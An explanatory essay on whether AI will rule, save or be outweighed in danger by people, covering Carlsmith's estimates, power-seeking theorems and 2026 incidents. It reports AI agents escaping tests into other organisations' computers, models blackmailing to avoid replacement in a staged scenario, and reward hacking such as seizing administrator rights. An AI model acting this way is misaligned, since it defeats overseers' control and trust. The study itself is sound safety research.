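# Whether AI will rule humanity or save it, and whether people are the greater danger

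## The three claims and what each would have to mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people normally need their minds to do. Since about 2022, most public attention has gone to general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write, program, translate and answer questions without a separate program for each job. Companies increasingly run these systems as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". Several companies want to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work.

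Three claims about AI compete in public debate: that it will come to rule people, that it will save them, and that the main danger is the people who control it. Each is vague enough that a supporter can defend a mild version while a critic attacks a silly one, so it is important to specify what would have to happen for each to be true.

### The claims at full strength

For AI to rule people, AI systems would have to hold decisive power over human affairs, and people would have to be unable to take it back. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain that power against humanity's will, or through a handover, in which people deliberately give AI lasting authority over decisions that govern society. It could also happen without such a decision, through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.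 If people cannot reverse the result, each of these is a loss of control, meaning they can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether it came suddenly or slowly.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, holds something close to the takeover version. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported his warning of coming "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that can acquire real power and resources. But he mostly fears that AI will kill people, which is a different outcome from ruling them. The term existential catastrophe covers human extinction and any other permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, including permanent rule by an AI that treats people badly. It might not cover rule by a kind AI, which is one way AI could both rule people and save them.

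The mild version of the claim that AI will save people is that AI helps them, which few dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though otherwise devoted to risks, acknowledges that doctors, scientists and teachers already get good use out of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the strong version into the title of his 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. For that version to be true, AI would have to remove large causes of death and poverty, and the gains would have to reach most people and outweigh the harm that the same systems bring. A still stronger version holds that humanity is more likely to survive with advanced AI than without it.

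The strongest form of the claim that people are the greater danger assumes that engineers succeed completely and superintelligence does whatever its owner tells it to. The owner would then have soldiers, police and clerks that never refuse an order, so a small group could seize power without thousands of willing helpers. This is called an AI-enabled coup. For smaller groups, such as criminals or terrorists, the claim depends on uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do something compared with other sources of help. If a poisoner could learn as much from a library, AI has added little to the danger from poisoners.

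None of these claims excludes the others. A dictator could own an AI that cures most cancers and use it to read every private message in the country. His subjects would live longer and have no way to remove him. If he later lost control of the AI, all three claims would have come true. Some writers hold two of them at once. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, hopes that AI will give everyone a chance at a better life and fears what people will do to each other with it. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that future AI with its own goals threatens catastrophe, and that obedient AI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophe because of what people would order it to do.

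### Butler, Dubarle and Wiener

The debate over whether to fear machines or their owners predates the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the possibility that machines would conquer mankind in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the scenario, the machines could not act by themselves, so they would act through people.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the question after the Second World War. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed it in the newspaper *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would gather figures on production, markets and average human psychology and predict the probable course of affairs. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every human game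 and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because the rules of human affairs change while people are playing. He also thought the system could be stable only if the mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one player or a few.

In chapter X of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener replied that the danger of the governing machine lay in "what man makes of" it. He feared that one person or a bloc of people would use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. The machine did not frighten him on its own account, because it was far too crude to take control of anybody.

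People still quote that line, usually without the premise under it. Wiener thought machines could not dominate people because they could not yet cope with the range of things people might do, and he called this the weakness "that saves us so far". The words "so far" matter because a few pages later he compared a learning machine to the genie in the bottle, which has no obligation to decide as its owner would. The psychologist Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, notes that the 1950 edition was darker still and warned of a new fascism dependent on the governing machine. Pinker thinks Wiener should have trusted open societies more. In his view, norms and institutions rather than technology explain almost all the differences in freedom of thought between countries and centuries, so people should make watching over their laws a higher priority than watching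 over their gadgets.

In the 1954 edition, Wiener judged the time not yet ripe for a chess machine that learned. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) could point to checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who wrote them. From this he argued against the common belief that a machine does only what its makers put into it and therefore stays open to correction. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, he argued, but a fast one can finish its work and do its damage long before they understand it.

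Wiener added that to control a machine, people need to be able to tell when to stop it as well as have a way to stop it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense where his legs are. The Singapore Consensus also defines control as both monitoring a system and intervening when necessary.

Wiener's worst example was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. Wiener wrote that the domination by machines that Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer", and he did not withdraw what he had said about the people who might use them.

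### Autumn 2026: the claim about people returns

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people want, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%. The public was ready to listen because both companies had disclosed that summer that their AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations'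 computers, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Within three months, several writers had answered that the public was afraid of the wrong thing. Franzen argued that any AI strong enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he was wrong, people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. He saw a much higher risk in people who train AI for destruction and release it. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, the columnist Hiltzik (2026) argued that everything AI does traces back at some level to human activity. He cited Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who regards extinction forecasts as prophecies based on untestable assumptions. In the newsletter post *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), SE Gyges argued that today's AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from people around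 the clock, and that people can turn it off. Gyges reserved the word "dangerous" for AI companies, which help governments with surveillance, hold enormous wealth and talk up an arms race with China.

These writers agree less than their headlines suggest. Franzen worries about attackers. Hiltzik blames careless operators who switched off safeguards or left agents unattended, and Gyges blames the companies and the officials who buy from them. Better policing of criminals would not prevent a company from forgetting to monitor its own agents.

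Hiltzik's main point is that human beings build and start every AI system, which nobody who fears a takeover denies. The two sides disagree about whether people can still stop a system once it is running. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agreed with Hiltzik. It accepted that the immediate lesson of the July breach was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. But it considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

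Gyges's argument about the plug has the same weakness as Wiener's line from the 1950s. It describes current conditions, which protect people only as long as they last. Machines could also depend on people and still have power over them. Butler imagined machines that could do nothing without human hands, yet he raised the prospect that they would conquer mankind.

### Misuse, misalignment and harm that nobody intends

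"People or AI" is a poor way to sort harms because it leaves out systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, treat these as a third category alongside malicious use and malfunctions.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as in fraud, hacking or weapons-making. Misuse, the more common term, is slightly broader. It means harm people cause when they use AI as they intend to, with or without malice. For example, an official who tracks dissidents with AI may sincerely believe he is protecting the public.

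A malfunction is a failure of a system to work as its developer or user intended. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control. The most important cause here is misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bengio and colleagues describe a small, harmless case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location, which looked the same during training as learning to collect the coin.

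Systemic risks come from the way widespread AI use changes behaviour, organisations and society. They include job losses and the decline of critical thinking among people who rely on AI for answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the related term "structural risks". "Structural harm" is a good name for damage that nobody intends and no single malfunction explains. The paper calls this category much bigger than the others but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often each need a separate remedy, so the amount of technical work on a danger is a bad guide to its size.

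The claim that AI will rule people fits more than one of these categories. A sudden loss of control counts as a malfunction, while gradual disempowerment is structural. AI rule could also begin as misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, a belief that people should have less control, or attachment to the AI itself.

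Even "loss of control" has more than one meaning in official use. Bengio and colleagues require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that runs out of control for a week before engineers shut it down could meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues used the stricter definition when they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

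### Four meanings of "main risk"

The word "main" is as ambiguous as the word "risk". The main risk can be the most likely, the worst, the soonest, or the one that extra effort would reduce the most. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which merges the first two meanings and leaves out the others. The figures below are invented, only to show that the same beliefs can make different risks the main one, depending on the meaning used.

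| Invented figures | People use AI to cause a mass-casualty disaster | An AI takeover ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 20% | 2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Chance multiplied by deaths | 2 million | 160 million |
| Earliest plausible year | 2027 | 2032 |
| Chance after an extra $10 billion of prevention | 10% | 1.99% |
| Expected deaths that the money prevents | 1 million | 800,000 |

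Someone who believed every number here could truthfully call people the main risk, because they are ten times as likely to cause the disaster and would do so sooner, or call AI the main risk, because its expected death toll is 80 times as high. People narrowly rank first in the last row because, in this example, money works well against misuse and hardly at all against takeover. If the $10 billion reduced the chance of takeover to 1.98% instead of 1.99%, it would prevent 1.6 million expected deaths and AI would rank first. Nobody can estimate such chances to a hundredth of a percentage point, so arguments about where effort does the most good are less reliable than they seem.

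Part of the autumn's quarrel was of this kind. Hubinger was talking about the worst outcome. Hiltzik was talking about the soonest, complaining that extinction warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as pollution from data centres and lost jobs. Franzen was mostly comparing likelihoods. They also disagree about some facts, especially how likely extinction is, but Hiltzik could be right about the present and Hubinger about the next ten years.

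Ranking dangers by deaths also biases the comparison. A dictatorship that AI made permanent might kill few people and so rank near the bottom, yet it could count as an existential catastrophe because it would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If that loss is given its full weight, people may rank at the top for severity as well.

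## Why an AI might take power, and why it might not want to

An AI takeover requires an AI system that has some use for power over people and can get it. The argument that such systems are coming does not depend on their being conscious or having feelings such as hatred. Here, an AI system has an aim if it keeps steering towards some result and tries another way when the first is blocked. A chess program, for example, has the aim of winning.

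### The argument as a chain

The argument has four steps. Companies build capable agents that pursue long-run aims. Training gives some of those agents aims that nobody chose. An agent can achieve nearly any aim more easily if it has more resources and stays switched on, so these agents have a reason to seek power. Finally, at least one of them succeeds, alone or with others. If any step fails, AI won't come to rule in this way, though it still could through gradual disempowerment or handover.

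Carlsmith (2021) makes a careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and adds the requirement that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

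Companies want planning agents because such agents can do more of a job without help. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that incentives to build them would be weak, for example because bundles of narrow tools could do the same work. That looks less likely now than it did in 2021, because companies sell agents widely. It is less clear that these agents have long-term goals, and an agent that repairs a program and then stops has little use for power.

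The link about training depends on how engineers make modern AI systems. They repeatedly adjust a system's internal numbers to improve its measured behaviour, rather than writing an aim into it, and whatever produces good behaviour during training survives. The agent that went to the coin's old spot is a harmless example. A system that can tell when people are testing it is more worrying, because it could behave well in tests whether or not it shared its makers' aims. Carlsmith points out that punishing a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect.

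This link would fail if engineers could train out the tendency to seek power, or read a system's aims directly. Gyges considers the problem largely solved because AI trained to follow instructions does so, and smarter systems are better at working out what people want. But a system could use that knowledge to deceive people, or ignore it when nobody is checking. Agents have already broken explicit rules in tests and in real incidents.

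Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different aims call for the same useful steps. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many sorts of agent pursue many sorts of objective. Money is an example, since it is useful to both a charity and a gangster. The link between having an aim and seeking power fails for an agent whose aim is modest or short-lived, or one that gives great weight to staying under human control.

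An AI that wanted power might still fail to get it. Carlsmith lists ways it might try, including hacking, earning or stealing money, renting computers to run more copies of itself, and taking over automated factories. He adds that each has limits. Large projects are hard to hide, hacking would have to beat the defences in place at the time, and people would have other AI systems on their side. But no single AI would need to take control by itself, just as humans hold power over chimpanzees as a group although no one human rules the world. Carlsmith considers this comparison suggestive but weak, because chimpanzees are also cleverer than mice and never controlled what happened to them.

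### Why staying on suits most aims

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes instrumental convergence mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

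A toy case shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other leads to a hall with *n* doors, and behind each door is a different outcome in which the agent can stay for ever. Now draw a random reward for shutdown and for each of the *n* other outcomes, independently and from the same continuous range. An agent that cares only about the long run will head for whichever outcome has the highest reward. All *n* + 1 outcomes have the same chance of being the highest, and only one of them is shutdown, so:

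probability that staying on is best = *n*/(*n* + 1)

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose a door, and shutdown is as likely to be the best outcome as any particular door. The probability that staying on is best is 1/2 with one door, 3/4 with three, and 99.9% with 999. Staying on is usually best because there are more doors, even though the agent has no dislike of shutdown.

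Turner and colleagues proved the theorem without random draws, by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Whenever shutdown has the highest number, swapping that number with another outcome's gives an arrangement in which the other outcome is better. So in at least half of the arrangements, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as accepting it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, meeting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Optimal players would therefore tend to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most of these are nothing like the game's real scoring.

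Turner and colleagues also defined a measure of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Seeking power is not always the best move. In one of their examples, moving towards the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

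The result about shutdown also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that values only the reward from its next step ignores the number of doors. It compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the hall, and each is equally likely to be higher.

### Why trained systems may behave differently

Developers do not choose reward functions at random. Suppose 95 out of 100 training runs produce an agent that prefers shutdown to any other outcome whenever its operator asks for it, and the other five produce agents with random aims. Even with 999 doors, only about 5% of the agents would resist shutdown. The formula applies only to the failures and does not measure how common they are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

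A trained system may not pursue reward at all, because reward is a signal that adjusts the system during training and may teach it to pursue something else. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. It picks up good and bad patterns of conduct from that writing that a random reward function would be very unlikely to produce.

Real agents are also rarely optimal, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. A less capable agent might never discover that avoiding shutdown would help it. This failure becomes less likely as agents improve, so Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in less idealised cases. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem makes it hard to dismiss power-seeking as a purely human trait, but it does not show how often training goes wrong.

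### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In April 2021 Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be true. He divided it into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows how much the overall probability would rise if one premise became certain and the rest stayed the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate, 2021 | Total if this premise were certain |
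|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI that understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
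| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six estimates multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. The old figures show how easily the total can change. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain, and agrees with the other four estimates, gets 9.9%. Also halving the probability that safe versions will prove much harder to build brings the total back down to 4.9%.

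The lowest estimates leave the most room for disagreement. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the defeat of humanity, because the gap between the two is so large. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a disaster of that size would give governments a strong reason to act. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

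Some critics object to multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps at all. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument seems less likely the more steps it is split into. They also forget to update the probabilities of later steps. If the early steps came true, AI would probably be hard to control, and the later steps should then look more likely.

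An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the steps tend to happen together. Multiplying still works if the second and third probabilities rise to 82% and about 89% to account for the earlier steps having happened.

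Carlsmith knew of these problems. He restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound. He thought his estimate might also be too high, because he suspected that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI.

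In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements showed that it was not. They argue that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise be zero, and that research might show this. Carlsmith uses numbers anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" hides disagreement. His figures are more useful for finding which premise two people disagree about than for setting a budget.

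### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their account, intelligence helped individuals among the violent primates from which humans descend to dominate others and so to reproduce. But orangutans are clever and mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct. Pinker agrees that people confuse intelligence with motivation.

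This is a good answer to films in which a computer turns on its makers out of fear or pride, but instrumental convergence doesn't assume any instinct. In a 2019 online exchange, collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing it, however small the risk of being switched off. If the risk is 1%, pressing it raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%.

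Russell's point is mathematically correct, but the robot presses the button only because nothing except coffee counts toward its goal. If the penalty for harming a person were more than a hundredth of the coffee's value, the best plan would be to leave the button alone. The robot also has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives. The real dispute is therefore whether engineers can build enough such restraints into an agent that works in the open world, where they cannot list every harmful action in advance. Turner's *review of debate on instrumental convergence* sides more often with Russell and his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but grants that LeCun and Zador made some good points.

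If intelligence does not bring a wish to rule, there is also little reason to share the popular hope, expressed by Franzen, that it will bring kindness. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As it became more intelligent, it would get better at losing and would not come to see that winning was right.

Pinker also argues against stories in which an AI takes an order too literally, such as one that turns people into paper clips because someone asked for paper clips. He says these stories require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a request. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a robot that robbed a shop to get paper clips quickly would not stay in use long enough for anyone to trust it with more responsibility.

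Both replies work well against a literal-minded machine, but less well against one that understands the request, passes the tests and pursues something else. People could also hand over power through many separate decisions rather than a single foolish one. Carlsmith expects many companies, some more careful than others, to put useful systems to work after test results that seem good, with the careless companies forcing the careful ones to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine the inside of a system and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

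### Pulling the plug

Pinker argues that an AI without human help would be a brain in a vat, because it would need people to build its processors and connect it to the physical world. Gyges makes a similar point about today's systems, but says some worry would be justified once an AI can get its own electricity, parts and warehouse with armed guards.

An AI might not have to own any of these things. If it had money, it could rent computers from a company that already pays for the electricity and the guards, and it could hire people for physical work. To switch it off, people would have to notice that something was wrong, find every copy, agree to act and accept the loss of whatever the system did for them. Carlsmith points out that a laboratory could simply shut down an AI it caught opening a Bitcoin wallet, but that this would be harder if the AI had copied itself onto an unknown number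 of computers. In the worst case, people might have to shut down the internet to get rid of it.

An AI's dependence on hardware and people still makes a quick takeover less likely. A copy of an AI is useless without hardware that can run it, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. An AI that needed people to keep the power stations running would also have a strong reason not to kill them, and to behave well until it no longer needed them. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term aims might cooperate for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. How long the ability to unplug an AI protects people therefore depends partly on robotics and on how much of the power supply and industry people automate.

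### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI must therefore gain power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which people can give to a system or withhold. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who also use AI.

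Keeping control then becomes fairly ordinary engineering. Companies can give a system only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit, make its actions reversible and monitor it with simpler, more reliable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

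Some capabilities, however, can give an AI power without anyone's permission. Withholding a password does not help much against a system that can break in or talk an employee into revealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends partly on their predictions that AI will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not think a chatbot that gets people to give £20 to charity is good evidence against the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step in their case, arguing that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies.

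The market argument has limits too. Agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, although both companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, and armed forces are the customers most likely to connect AI to weapons.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Many people who fear a takeover think such a break is likely, so they disagree with him partly about what will happen and when.

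### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, make the most forceful case for the other side. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. They want governments to agree internationally to stop the race to build it.

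They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems do not end up with the aims they were trained for. They mainly compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, but humans came to want things that used to go along with that, such as sweet food and sex. Once they had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might want things that go along with helpfulness only while its options are limited. A superintelligence would have more options, and few strange aims are best served by keeping people alive. It could use the land and energy people depend on without hating anyone.

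Zador and LeCun drew the opposite lesson from evolution, but the two lessons are compatible, because an AI could lack a primate's ambition and still have aims that nobody chose. The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that engineers can examine a system, retrain it and try again, while natural selection could not inspect a human brain or adjust in advance for contraception. Carlsmith makes a similar point about humans and chimpanzees, though he also finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning sobering.

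Near-certainty is a much stronger claim than serious concern. For six premises like Carlsmith's to multiply to 95%, they would have to average more than 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur who plays a top chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing any of its moves. This argument is persuasive if the AI is vastly superior and already wants something incompatible with human survival, but it does not show that training will produce an AI that wants such a thing, which is the point Gyges, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute most.

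Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try, and this is their hardest argument to answer. Engineers normally learn from failures, and they can study the failures of weak AI systems. But the first AI able to defeat humanity will be in a situation where nobody has been able to test it, and a failure there would leave nobody to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe organisations will avoid that situation by giving AI more important jobs only after it has done well in less important ones. Carlsmith expects warnings as well but doubts they will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, for example, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

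## What AI systems have done against their makers' wishes

Carlsmith expected warnings before any catastrophe, and by late 2026 there had been several. They mostly concern one step of the takeover argument, the claim that training gives some AI systems aims nobody chose. Some came from tests researchers staged, and others from agents that broke into real computers.

### Blackmail in an invented company

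In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models the job of office agent at a fictional company. A model could learn from the company's email that the engineer about to replace it with another AI system was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead (Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that other developers' models also resorted to blackmail. The highest rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

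The main objection is that the researchers had closed off the model's other options. A rate of 96% in a situation built around blackmail is very weak evidence of how often an agent would try blackmail in a real office. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the results. The models may also have been continuing a familiar plot, since human writing includes many stories about threatened machines that fight back.

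Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only playing a part, since they should then have behaved worst when they took the scene for fiction. A model's statement is weak evidence of why it acts as it does, but the result supports the worry that systems able to tell a test from real use may behave better when tested.

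*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since changed the way it trains its models. Newer models still fail in other staged situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which leading models from the past year sabotaged code, assisted fraud, attached false labels to data and coached whistleblowers. A model that assists fraud may be too obedient, while one that coaches a whistleblower may be putting its own judgement above its employer's. These case studies show that such behaviour can occur, but they do not measure how common it is.

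### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking is a more ordinary kind of misbehaviour, and there is much more evidence of it. After a language model has learned from human writing, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including cheating if it scores well.

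OpenAI found examples in its own training records. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took administrator rights over its test computer to change the time, and this also earned a reward. Most of the hacks OpenAI has found amount to looking up an answer on a public website or in an old version of a file, and the company has patched most of the hacks it found. Companies want agents to find some shortcuts, so they cannot simply train models to avoid them all.

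A model could learn many separate tricks in this way, or it could learn one general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The general habit is more worrying because it would carry over to new situations. It is also hard to detect, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what they want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model sides with its grader or with its developer's leaders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. If the model sided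 with the grader, the first copy would break the promise more often, and if it sided with the leaders, the second copy would.

The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in the same reinforcement learning run, with about 300 trials for each figure below.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
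|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether the late version had simply become more responsive to anything it read, Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding tests with harmless questions of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, while the balance of influence among other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, a version that researchers had trained to reward hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

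These versions of o3 had no safety training and OpenAI never sold them, so the figures are not measurements of a commercial product. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. Reading the documents about honesty made it honest, apparently because it then predicted that honesty would be rewarded.

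The test is hard to repeat on finished models because they can recognise it. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The experiment also cannot show whether a model pursues reward as an end in itself or seeks approval to protect some other aim. A model that pursues only a high score on the current task is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but one that behaves well to protect another aim from retraining is closer to what the takeover argument describes.

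### The break-in at Hugging Face

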